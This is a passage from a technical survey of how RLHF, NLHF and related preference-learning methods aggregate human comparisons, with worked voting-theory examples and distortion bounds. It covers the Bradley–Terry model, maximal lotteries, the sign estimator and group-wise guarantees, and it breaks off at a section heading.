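But the model may not fit the pooled choices of several groups, even if it fits each group separately. Suppose that half of the people choose according to scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have no preference. When their choices are pooled, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Under the model, multiplying those odds gives the odds that A beats C, which implies that A wins 83% of the time, but A actually wins 74% of the time.

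When the condition fails, training settles on the closest Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this is the model with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. They checked this in a simulation with 16 responses. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the predicted target whether or not the data had Bradley–Terry form. The average error in predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points for data with that form, but only to 6.6 points for data without it. Most of the 6.6 points comes from wrongly assuming Bradley–Terry form, and no amount of further data would remove that part of the error.

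### The choice of pairs changes the verdict

Because of this weighting, the collective ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collects. In the example, B ranks first because it beats C by a large margin. If annotators compare each pair containing C less than 57% as often as they compare A with B, A ranks first instead, even though nobody's preferences have changed. For example, with 80% of comparisons between A and B and 10% for each of the other pairs, the fitted scores are 1.12 for A, 0.82 for B and 0 for C.

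Halpern and colleagues' version of the Borda result covers some unequal sampling. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the scores rank responses by their win rate against a random draw from that distribution. If A and B are equally common, A comes first when C makes up less than 22% of the draws.

Even if responses that the language model rarely writes should not affect the result, training changes which responses are rare, so this dependence can reverse the ranking between rounds. Suppose that a developer collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, trains with τ = 0.1 and then gathers comparisons from the new model, which writes B 90% of the time, A 10% and C almost never. In the second round, A wins 59% of the time against a random draw and B only 49%, counting identical responses as ties. The second reward model would therefore rank A above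 B, whereas the first ranked B above A.

Paraphrases have a similar effect. Suppose two rewordings of B are added that people cannot tell apart from the original, and all five responses are compared equally often. A now has three opponents that it beats 60% of the time, so its Borda score rises to 0.588. Half of B's comparisons are now against its own copies, and it wins only half of those, so its score falls to 0.575, below A's. Extra copies of C would instead help B. Language models tend to produce many versions of a few answers, and Halpern and colleagues argue that the number of versions reflects how developers sample and filter responses as much as what people want.

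In 2025, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the set. Three near-copies of a response then split roughly the weight that one would have had. If people's preferences change gradually across this space, adding a near-copy has little effect on the scores. Someone still has to choose how to measure the distance between responses, and two answers with similar wording may differ in the one respect that annotators care about.

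With limited data, the choice of pairs also affects how well the model predicts new comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instructions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on HH matched 74% of the test labels, and the one trained on SHP, another dataset of human preferences, matched 78%. The HH model gave responses more widely separated scores, but its training pairs contained less information about the kinds of difference that mattered in the test. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

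### If each pair has only one label

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice even though it can fail to give the highest score to a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one head-to-head. They answer that in most datasets only one person labels each pair, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. Under these conditions, they argue, the reward model does rank the Condorcet winner first if there is one.

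With one label per pair, a response that beats all others has won every comparison it took part in, so the data contain no losses to lower its score. Xiao and colleagues define a majority as more than half of the *observed* comparisons between two responses, so when there is only one comparison, a single person's choice counts as the majority. The result therefore concerns the Condorcet winner of the dataset, which can differ from the population's.

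In the 60/55/90 example, a majority of the population prefers A to each rival. If one random person judges each pair, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.60 × 0.55 = 33%, B with probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%, and C with probability 4.5%. In the remaining 26.5% of cases, the three responses form a cycle, so none beats both others. A reward model that correctly identifies the dataset's winner is therefore more likely to pick B than A.

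Real reward models also share weights across prompts and similar responses, so they cannot fit every label separately. To the extent that they average over similar pairs, they again estimate something like a win rate. The single-label argument may therefore apply less to actual RLHF than it appears to, though how much less is an empirical question.

When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their answers with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. This result depends on the recorded majorities being right. With 101 people per pair, they favour A in both of its contests only about 83% of the time, mainly because A's lead over C is narrow.

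Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems use majority labels and treat the minority's answers as noise. Majority labels discard even the partial information about strength of preference that win rates contain, because a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF fails their criterion for fairness between subgroups.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

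Sometimes no response beats all the others. If a third of people rank three responses ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Any single ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Xiao and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that even with only three labellers, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

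A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses rather than a ranking of them. It is defined by a game in which two players each choose a distribution and draw a response from it, and a random member of the population decides which response is better. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average, whatever distribution the other player chooses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. In the cycle above, it gives each response a probability of one third, as in rock-paper-scissors. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, so in the 60/55/90 example it picks A.

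Munos and colleagues applied this game to language models in Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, rather than to score each response. They then train the language model against opponents derived from its own earlier versions until no other distribution of responses would beat it more than half the time. As in RLHF, a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the language model near the reference model, and the same penalty applies to its opponent. For a single prompt with a fixed set of responses and no penalty, the result is exactly the maximal lottery.

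NLHF still needs only the win-rate matrix, so it cannot recover anything the matrix leaves out. Comparing a pair more often gives the developer a more precise estimate of its win rate but, with enough data, does not change the outcome. Adding exact copies of a response only splits its probability among them. But a reworded version that beats a Condorcet winner 50.1% of the time, and does equally well against every other response, takes all of the winner's probability.

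A small change in the mix of annotators can also flip a narrow majority and sharply change the result. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider two language groups comparing three AI models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats both others and model 2 beats model 3, each with 80% of the votes. Among Spanish speakers, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3 and model 3 beats model 1, again with 80% each. If English speakers make up 49% of the population, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 49.5% each. At 51%, model 1 gets all the probability, although its win rate against model 3 has risen by only about one percentage point.

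In votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), Khalaf and colleagues found that the maximal lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did noticeably worse in some languages. They propose a robust lottery that maximises the worst result across groups, which divided the probability among four models on the same votes. This method requires knowing which group each vote came from.

### How much average utility each rule can lose

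We can compare these methods directly by their distortion. NLHF's distortion never exceeds the lower bound for one comparison per person, which is about 2.5 at β = 5, but Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO can do worse.

The proof for NLHF uses the two slopes of the Bradley–Terry curve whose ratio is F. Let L be the slope where two utilities are nearly equal, which is β/4, and l the smaller average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. If U is average utility, then for any two responses

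win rate of x against y − ½ ≤ L × U(x) − l × U(y)

The same holds for distributions of responses. Let x be the distribution that NLHF produces and y the best one available. Since x wins at least half the time against any distribution, the left-hand side is at least 0, so U(y) is at most F times U(x), where F = L/l.

RLHF without the penalty selects the Borda winner, which wins at least half of its comparisons with a random response but may win fewer than half against the best response. The proof therefore has to use the average response as an intermediate step, which introduces a second factor of F.

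| β | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF's distortion can be as high as the last column shows. They show that it is always greater than NLHF's when there are at least three responses. For large β, it is between about β, which is twice NLHF's distortion, and a multiple of β².

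With the penalty, the fair comparison is with the best distribution that stays equally close to the reference model. NLHF's guarantee still holds, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β. The following population, adapted from the proof with β = 5, shows why.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

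Z is the best response by far. X beats Z 3.2% of the time, and Y beats Z 3.6% of the time because the three people who love Y nearly always choose it. In a direct comparison, X beats Y 71% of the time. But if the developer draws Z 200 times as often as X or Y, almost all comparisons involve Z, and Y scores higher than X.

This would be harmless if the language model could learn to write Z. But if the reference model almost never writes Z and divides its answers between X and Y, the penalty prevents this, and training selects Y over X. Average utility is then 0.03 instead of the 0.194 that X would have given, a ratio of 6.5. With group sizes chosen to maximize the ratio, it can approach 8.7 at β = 5 and about 640 at β = 10. NLHF would compare X and Y directly and select X.

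If the developer does not draw the two responses in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even at a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues see this as a possible problem for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These worst cases are weak evidence of how RLHF treats ordinary populations. The exponential result holds only when people mostly judge responses that the reference model hardly ever writes. In InstructGPT, by contrast, most of the responses people compared came from the model that had learned from written answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference model. Their analysis also treats each prompt separately, and nobody has shown that real utilities resemble those in the proofs. NLHF has a better guarantee, but it does not always give a better result. In the 60/55/90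 example, it chooses A, which has the lower average utility if people value their second choice at 0.5.

### When a limited reward model overrules everyone

If each response has its own independent score, as we have assumed so far, RLHF at least scores x above y whenever every annotator prefers x to y, as the Borda count would. This property is called unanimity or Pareto optimality. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed that it can fail when the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, even if every annotator's utility is also a weighted sum of those features and the developer sees everyone's full preferences. It can fail with the Bradley–Terry loss and with a broad class of other loss functions.

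Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that has only one annotator. Each response has two features, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator weights the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 1, so A is worth 0.5, C is worth 0.05 and B is worth 0. A reward model is then fitted whose squared weights must sum to 1. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, about 0.998 against 0.06 on the second. It correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks B above C.

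The limit on the weights forces a trade-off. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which is far from the others in the first feature, so a large weight on that feature lowers the loss a lot. B and C are so close together that ranking them correctly barely changes the loss. With a single annotator, removing the limit would solve the problem. When annotators disagree, their conflicting answers have the same effect as a limit, because any large score difference on a disputed pair incurs a heavy loss on the answers that contradict it. The model can then misrank a pair on which everyone agrees, because the disputed pairs affect the loss more.

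Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimity, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer, bounded weights and any fixed width of at least two. Their example for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or eight for a quadratic, and two groups that make up two thirds and one third of the annotators. A polynomial of much higher degree could fit those particular responses, but there would be a larger example in which it also violates unanimity.

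These results matter less when the voters are thousands of annotators, because somebody will nearly always dissent and strict unanimity is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat written principles as the voters instead. A developer with two principles, helpfulness and harmlessness, could end up with a reward model that prefers a response that is worse on both. They prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common in trained models.

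The 2024 paper restored unanimity by replacing the loss with a voting rule adapted to responses with known features. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss but change the data. They prove, under some further assumptions, that a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the differences between paired responses' feature vectors are equally common in every direction and all have the same length. Even then, the fitted ranking can contradict the majority on some pairs when another ranking would agree with the majority on every pair. Pairs sampled from a language model are unlikely to meet either condition, so a developer would have to select or reweight them. Hollender and Kraiczy do not establish how well this would work if the conditions were met only approximately.

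## Assumptions and group information that make one comparison per person go further

One comparison per person leaves average utility undetermined because people could hold any combination of utilities. The impossibility proof by Gölz and colleagues relies on a population in which the majority is almost indifferent about everything. A developer who can rule out such populations can learn more from the same comparisons. They might assume that utility depends on known features of a response, or that people's deviations from the average balance out. They might also record which groups each annotator belongs to, and give different groups different responses.

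### Linear utilities and the average person

In the linear model of Ge and colleagues, each person has a vector v of D weights, one for each feature of a response. Their utility for a response x is the weighted sum of its features, v · x. Each vector has length one, so more weight on one feature leaves less for the others.

Only the difference between two responses then matters. A person who makes no errors prefers x to y if v · (x − y) is positive, or in other words if v points within 90 degrees of x − y. Let q be this difference scaled to length one. The developer draws q at random with all directions equally likely, finds a prompt and two responses that differ in that direction, and asks one person whether they prefer x. The estimate of the average person is

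(sum of q over all "yes" answers) / (c × n)

where c is about 0.4/√D when D is large.

To see why this works, suppose one person answered every possible question. They would say yes to the half that point within 90 degrees of v. Each of these questions has a mirror image across v, which points equally far along v but the opposite way sideways, and the person would say yes to that one too. The sideways parts cancel in the average, so it points exactly along v. By symmetry, its length c is the same for everyone, so averaging over people as well gives c times the average of their vectors. Each person actually answers only one question, but the developer assigns questions at random, so the sample average estimates the same quantity.

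A developer needs only the average vector to compare responses by average utility, because the average of v · x over people equals the dot product of the average vector and x. This holds even for responses and prompts that nobody has judged.

Ge and colleagues prove that a number of people of order D/ε² is enough to estimate the average vector with an error of ε. Working out the estimator's variance gives about πD/ε². With D = 4,096, as in LLaMA 7B, and ε = 0.1, this is 1.3 million people. The developer would then know the average utility of any response whose feature vector has length one to within about 0.1. The 90,051 people who had voted in Chatbot Arena by January 2024 would have been enough for fewer than 300 dimensions at the same error, even if each had answered a suitable random question. Counting each "no" as a "yes" to the opposite question would halve the number of people needed.

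Ge and colleagues show that the method still works if people make Bradley–Terry errors, but c is smaller. In 4,096 dimensions, a random question is almost perpendicular to everybody's vector, so the typical gap in utility is only 0.016. At β = 5, people pick the response they prefer 52% of the time. That makes c about 20 times smaller, so the developer needs about 400 times as many people, or more than 500 million. With 20 features, about 20,000 people would be enough. A developer would therefore have to find a short list of features that captures what people care about, or ask about responses that differ far more.

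### How other questions reveal strength of preference

This result is compatible with the impossibility result for single comparisons because the two make different assumptions about people and questions. For example, responses to the user who has suffered a loss might vary in how secular they are and how much practical advice they give.

| | Weight on secular | Weight on practical |
|---|---|---|
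| 75 people | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 25 people | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −0.10 | 0.73 |

If two responses are equally practical, the more secular one wins 75% of comparisons when people make no errors. But its average utility is lower, because the 25 people who prefer the other response feel much more strongly about the difference. It is impossible to tell how strongly people feel from their answers to this one question.

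A developer can infer the strength of preferences from questions in other directions, even if each person answers only one question and different people answer different ones. Across all the questions in which one response is more secular and the two also differ in practicality, by varying amounts and in either direction, the 25 people never choose the more secular response. The 75 choose it only 56% of the time, because practicality usually decides their choice. Overall, the more secular response wins 42% of these comparisons. Strength can be inferred because a difference in another attribute can override a weak preference but not a strong one.

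In the population that Gölz and colleagues construct, the majority hardly cares about any difference between responses. No feature could outweigh its faint dislike of A, so asking a different question would not help. But if every vector has length one and questions can point in any direction, someone who barely distinguishes A from B must care about something else, and some question will reveal it.

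This also reverses the role of errors, which help reveal weak preferences when there is no structure. Here, how choices change from question to question reveals how strong preferences are, and Ge and colleagues find that this signal is strongest when people make no errors.

Fixing the length of the vectors is partly a decision about fairness. Doubling all of someone's utilities would not change any of their error-free choices, so we cannot tell from the data whether one person cares more than another overall. If people do differ, the estimator still gives them equal influence. It recovers the average of their directions, which could favour a different response from the one with the highest average utility. Some developers might prefer this to letting the people with the strongest preferences dominate, but equal influence is an assumption that the data cannot test.

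The other assumptions are easier to test. If utility is linear in the chosen features, two pairs of responses whose features differ in the same direction should have the same win rate, even if the pairs answer different prompts. If people's choices contain errors, the differences must also be equally large. Developers can check this prediction with one comparison per person, and they can also measure how widely the feature differences in a dataset spread. If no two responses differ in some direction, no estimator can recover people's average weight on it. Ge and colleagues leave open what developers can learn when they can't ask about every direction.

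### Opposed camps stay hidden

Even when utilities are linear, one comparison per person does not show how much people disagree. Ge and colleagues give an example in which half the population has vectors close to v and the other half has vectors close to −v. The average vector is zero, and the two halves give opposite answers to every question, so every win rate is 50% whatever v is.

With two features, the camps might disagree about either how secular or how practical a response should be. Consider a response with the features (1, 0), which is secular and average in practicality. If the camps disagree about secularity, half the people value it at 1 and half at −1. If they disagree about practicality, everyone values it at about 0. Its average utility is 0 in both cases, but a developer who wants to avoid dividing people should reject it in the first case and could safely use it in the second.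 Single comparisons can't show which case applies.

More generally, people with exactly opposite vectors cancel out. The proofs by Ge and colleagues imply that one comparison per person can show how many more people hold a view than hold its exact opposite, but not how many hold each. Recovering the spread requires a second answer from the same person or an answer that records how strong the preference is.

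### If disagreement is symmetric

The kind of training that developers already use distorts the average when people's vectors have different lengths. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, if utilities are linear and feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted vector points in the direction of a weighted average of people's vectors. Each person's weight is the variance of their answers, averaged over questions, so people who choose consistently get less weight than people who are often unsure.

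If all vectors have the same length and differences are equally common in every direction, everyone gets the same weight, and ordinary Bradley–Terry training finds the direction of the average person. But when some people care more than others, training gives less weight to those who care more. Someone whose vector has length 10 moves the result only 1.9 times as much as someone whose vector has length 1. Aouad and colleagues write that training ignores the most decided people in the limit. By their formula, though, only the weight goes to zero, and the person's total influence levels off at about 1.9 times that of someone whose vector has length 1.

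The paper assumes that disagreement is symmetric instead of fixing the lengths. Each person's utility is the population average plus a personal deviation, and opposite deviations are equally common. Economists' most common model of varied tastes, in which people's weights follow a normal distribution, meets this condition. The paper states the assumption for each response separately, but its proof also needs the difference between two responses' deviations to be symmetric.

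Suppose that the average utility of A is higher than that of B by t. Under symmetry, people come in matched pairs, one of whom prefers A by t + e and the other by t − e. With β = 1, their chances of choosing A add up to

σ(t + e) + σ(t − e)

If t is 0, the sum is 1, because σ(e) and σ(−e) add up to 1. Raising t raises both terms. So for any pair of responses A and B, A wins more than half of its comparisons with B if and only if it has the higher average utility.

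Ordinary training can still get the order wrong, since it does not follow the majority on each pair. Adapting an example from the paper, suppose half the people have the weights (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), for an average of (1, 0). If one response's features differ from another's by (−0.1, 1), its average utility is 0.1 lower and it loses 52 to 48. But people with the longer weight vector count for less in the fit, so the fitted weights are proportional to (1, 0.23), and the reward model gives the losing response the higher score.

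The sign estimator changes only the loss function, replacing the logarithmic loss with the share of comparisons in which the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. Each wrong prediction adds the same amount to the loss, however far apart the scores are, so the best score function matches the majority preference on each pair wherever possible. If every response has its own independent score, this amounts to Kemeny's rule. In the 60/55/90 example, the sign estimator ranks A first, whereas ordinary training ranks B first.

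Aouad and colleagues prove that, with symmetric disagreement and unlimited data, the resulting scores rank the compared responses in the same order as average utility. The scores do not recover the size of the gaps in average utility. For linear utilities, the method finds the exact direction of the average vector if feature differences occur in every direction and include small ones. The angular error shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes about eight times as many comparisons. Most statistical estimates need only four times as many, but the paper reports that earlier methods for equally general populations slow down sharply as D grows.

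Wide disagreement also makes the majority harder to see. If A is better on average by 0.1 and everyone agrees, A wins 52.5% of comparisons. If half the people deviate from that average by 3 in A's favour and half by 3 in B's, A wins only 50.5%. Minimising the number of wrong predictions is also computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sudden jump between right and wrong with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. This makes the method easy to add to existing code, but the guarantee applies only to the exact minimum, which training might not reach.

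#### Results on simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 personas, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona and asked for the probability that this person would prefer one response to another, using 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear utility with 2,880 features to each persona and treated the average of the fitted vectors as the truth.

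| | Angle from the true average | Pairs ranked differently from the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63° | 11.6% |
| Sign estimator | 42° | 8.2% |
| Ordinary training, larger deviations | 74° | 18.2% |
| Sign estimator, larger deviations | 50° | 11.2% |

These results are for 200,000 comparisons. In the last two rows, the researchers used the largest setting for deviations from the average. The sign estimator also did better than a method that uses five answers from each person to sort people into two, three or five inferred groups.

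The researchers did not make the personas symmetric, so the gain does not depend on exact symmetry. But they generated the comparisons from the fitted linear utilities, so the linear assumption was true by construction. The personas also disagreed only mildly. On a random question, two of them differed by an average of 10 percentage points in their probability of choosing a response. The researchers did not test whether the method would do as well with real annotators.

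If responses differed equally often in every direction, an angle of 63° would mean ranking 35% of pairs wrongly, not 12%. Presumably most of these pairs differ in directions where the two sets of weights agree. This suggests that ordinary preference data are far from meeting the requirement of Ge and colleagues' estimator, which needs questions in every direction.

#### When symmetry fails

The symmetry assumption excludes the populations that make average utility difficult to learn, such as those in which a small group has an intense preference. In the population described earlier, 75% of people prefer A by 0.2 and 25% prefer B by 1, so B has the higher average utility, but A wins 55% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues use a similar example to show that ordinary training can choose the wrong response. The sign estimator also chooses A here, because both methods follow the majority when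 there are only two responses. It therefore offers little to a developer who is worried about minorities with intense preferences.

One comparison per person can sometimes refute the assumption that disagreement is symmetric. Under that assumption, majorities follow average utility and cannot form a cycle, so a well-established cycle in the win rates would show that the assumption is false. The absence of cycles would prove little, since two responses can never form one. A better test would measure how strongly a sample of people feel about the responses and check whether the deviations on one side of the average are larger than those on the other.

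### If the developer knows people's groups

So far, everyone has received the same response. Services with user accounts often have some information about the person asking, such as their settings or custom instructions, and can use it to give different people different responses. Suppose half of the users value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half the reverse. Giving everyone the same response yields an average utility of 0.5. If the service has recorded group information that distinguishes the two halves, it can give each half its preferred response, and the average rises to 1.

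Group labels can help even when everyone must get the same response. If members of each group have identical utilities, a developer who knows β can solve the Bradley–Terry formula for each group's utility gap. In the earlier example, where 75% prefer A by 0.2 and 25% prefer B by 1, the developer could calculate both gaps from the groups' separate win rates and find that B is better on average. But the same win rates could also arise if people within each group disagreed, and then this calculation could be wrong.

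If no one belongs to more than one group, a developer can run NLHF separately for each group. But real groups overlap, and a person who is over 50, a parent and an expert still needs one answer. Six groups can form as many as 63 combinations, so treating each combination as its own group would leave few comparisons in each.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) that learns from overlapping groups together. It treats one prompt with m possible responses. For each group, it keeps a probability distribution over the responses, which starts at the reference model's distribution, and a weight that determines how much the group counts. It then goes through users one at a time:

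1. The algorithm takes a weighted average of the distributions for the user's groups. This is the mixture it would currently serve to that user.
2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and the user picks the better one. (In a simpler version, all pairs are equally likely.)
3. The winner gets a positive score and the loser a negative one. If the mixture gives four responses 25% each, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5. If the winner had only 10% and the loser had 70%, they are +0.875 and −0.125, so a surprising win does more for the winner.
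4. Each of the user's groups shifts its distribution towards the winner and away from the loser, without moving further from the reference model than a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
5. A group gains weight if its own distribution scored better than the mixture and loses weight if it scored worse.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. A new user's group memberships determine the distribution their response comes from, and the user doesn't have to compare anything.

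The guarantee extends the idea behind NLHF to each group. With enough comparisons, no fixed distribution within the limit would beat the policy by more than a small margin in any group, and this holds for all groups at once. If individuals follow the Bradley–Terry model, the upper bound on each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed distribution for that group, then approaches the bound for single comparisons, which is 2.53 at β = 5. With ordinary NLHF, this bound applies only to the population as a whole.

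The margin depends on the number of sampled people who belong to the group. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the main part of the margin is proportional to

√((m − 1) / (n × p))

so the smallest group determines how many people the developer has to ask. Guaranteeing the same margin for a group that makes up 1% of the population takes about 100 times as many people as for the whole population. The number of groups matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm. If all pairs are equally likely, m − 1 becomes m(m − 1)/2.

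Brodkey and colleagues' formula has large constants. With four responses, six groups and a divergence limit of 0.5, it requires about 190,000 members of a group to guarantee a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence. At that margin, another distribution could still win 55% of comparisons against the policy.

How much group labels help depends on how informative they are about preferences. Brodkey and colleagues show that if group membership is unrelated to people's utilities, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case bound. But if a group's members largely agree, the group's guarantee is much stronger. Suppose the members would get an average utility of 0.80 if each received their own favourite, and 0.75 from the best single distribution. At β = 5, with unlimited data, the worst-case bound guarantees the group only 0.30, while the bound for groups that agree guarantees 0.67.

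Brodkey and colleagues also describe a new result that requires no group labels. They report that Oko and colleagues (2026) proved that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, at least for β of 1 or more, if training caps the fitted scores and both responses in each comparison are sampled independently from the reference model. The exponential losses described earlier arise when the compared responses come from elsewhere. The result concerns one policy for everyone, so it does not protect particular groups.

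#### The coffee experiment

To measure average utility directly, Brodkey and colleagues used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which participants rated four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and derived one comparison from each training participant, counting the higher-rated coffee as preferred and breaking ties at random. They set some people aside to choose the groups, which left 3,369 participants. One of the six groups included everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

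The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs and measured on people who were not in the training data.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| Serving the four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

The worst-served group got about 93% of the utility of its own best distribution with GLHF and about 78% with NLHF. Most of the gain comes from the group labels, since the same algorithm without them does little better than NLHF. Serving coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned one distribution for everyone. Those methods raised average utility but lowered it for several groups.

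The divergence limit, which also applied to the benchmark, kept every distribution fairly close to random, so no coffee's probability exceeded about 73%. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment and had already seen the data, so they call the study exploratory. The worst-case theory cannot explain the result, because it gives no finite bound on distortion when people choose without errors, and even its guaranteed margin is too wide to be useful with about 3,000 training participants. When people chose with errors at β = 4, the gap was similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

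In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Random answers did much worse this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

With one comparison per person, a developer can partly check whether group labels are useful, but can't check symmetry. If each answer comes with the annotator's groups, the developer can estimate a separate win-rate matrix for each group and see whether the matrices differ. They do not show whether people within a group agree, because a win rate of 50% among parents is as ambiguous as one in the whole population. The guarantee also covers only the groups that the developer named before training. A minority spread evenly across all of those groups gets no protection of its own, and to find it the developer would have to infer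 groups from people's answers.

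## What several different comparisons from the same person add

Two answers from one person can settle a question that one answer from each of a million people cannot. Every win rate is 50% in both of the electorates described earlier. In the first, half of the people rank the responses ABC and half rank them CBA. In the second, half rank them BAC and half rank them CAB. Suppose a developer asks each person both "A or B?" and "B or C?", and people make no errors.

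| Answers from one person | ABC/CBA electorate | BAC/CAB electorate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, and B over C | 50% | 0% |
| A over B, and C over B | 0% | 50% |
| B over A, and B over C | 0% | 50% |
| B over A, and C over B | 50% | 0% |

Each question alone still splits both electorates evenly, but no combination of answers occurs in both. A developer who knows that the electorate is one of these two can therefore tell which from one person's pair of answers. Random errors reduce the difference but don't remove it. With β = 5 and utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a person's first, second and third choices, 43% of the ABC/CBA electorate choose A over B and B over C, compared with 4% of the other, so a few dozen people would be enough to tell the electorates apart.

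For this to work, the developer has to store both answers under one identifier. A random number is enough, since nobody needs to know who the person is. If the developer shuffles the answers into separate rows, only the 50% win rates remain. Linking also matters when both answers concern the same pair. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it reveals persistent disagreement that can't be detected from unlinked answers.

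With three responses, two linked comparisons per person are enough to show how the population divides among the six rankings. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must have the ranking ABC, so the share of people who give those two answers is the share with that ranking. The same two questions also measure the share with CBA. Two other pairs of questions, put to other people, cover the remaining four rankings.

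Finding each response's share of first choices can take more than two comparisons per person when there are four responses. In a population that Halpern and colleagues construct, a quarter of the people rank A first and nobody ranks B first. Swapping A and B doesn't change the share of people who hold each ranking of any three responses. Checking the remaining cases shows that it also doesn't change the joint answers to pairs of questions such as "A or B?" and "C or D?". Two comparisons per person therefore can't reveal whether A or B is the first choice of that quarter. Three comparisons are enough, because A's share of first choices is the share of people who choose it over each of its three rivals. For ten responses, the same method takes nine comparisons per person.

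### Hidden types and the questions that expose them

Statisticians faced a version of this problem before RLHF, in work on mixtures of rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (Mao and Wu, 2020) studies how to recover the rankings in a mixed population from groups of pairwise comparisons. The number of comparisons in each group matters, as a simple construction shows.

Suppose people differ on whether they like responses to be secular or religious, short or long, and formal or casual. In one population, everyone likes either none or exactly two of the properties secular, short and formal. In another, everyone likes exactly one or all three. Each population therefore has four types of people, which we take to be equally common. A developer asks about each property separately, using pairs of responses that differ only in that property.

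Every win rate is 50% in both populations. Two answers from each person don't distinguish the populations either, since all four combinations of answers occur 25% of the time in both. A third answer does, because nobody in the first population chooses the secular, the short and the formal response, while a quarter of the second do. With eight types and four properties, the same construction would make the populations indistinguishable even with three answers per person. The more types a population may contain, the more answers a developer may need from each person.

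But a different question would have distinguished the two populations with only one answer per person. Suppose each person compares a response that is secular, short and formal with one that is religious, long and casual, and cares equally about the three properties. Someone who likes two of the first response's properties will choose it, and someone who likes only one will choose the second response. The first response therefore wins 75% of comparisons in the first population and 25% in the second. If utility is a sum over properties, making people trade one property against another provides information that separate questions don't.

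Other assumptions can also replace a second comparison from each person. Suppose that three responses lie on a line in the order A, B, C, and that people prefer whichever response is closer to their own position. Only four rankings are then possible, because nobody can like B least, and one comparison per person is enough to determine the share of people who hold each ranking. If every pair had a win rate of 50%, for example, half the people would have to rank the responses ABC and the other half CBA. But according to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Tatli and colleagues showed in 2024 that pooled comparisons cannot recover the full distribution of rankings in a space with enough dimensions for every ranking to be possible.

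A developer could instead assume that the population consists of two groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With five responses, the nine unknowns are four score differences in each group and the size of one group. The win-rate matrix supplies ten numbers, which might be enough to determine them. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) examines polynomial equations of this kind. But having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, because two groups of equal size with exactly opposite scores produce a 50% win rate for every pair, whatever those scores are.

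### What the moments of a population describe

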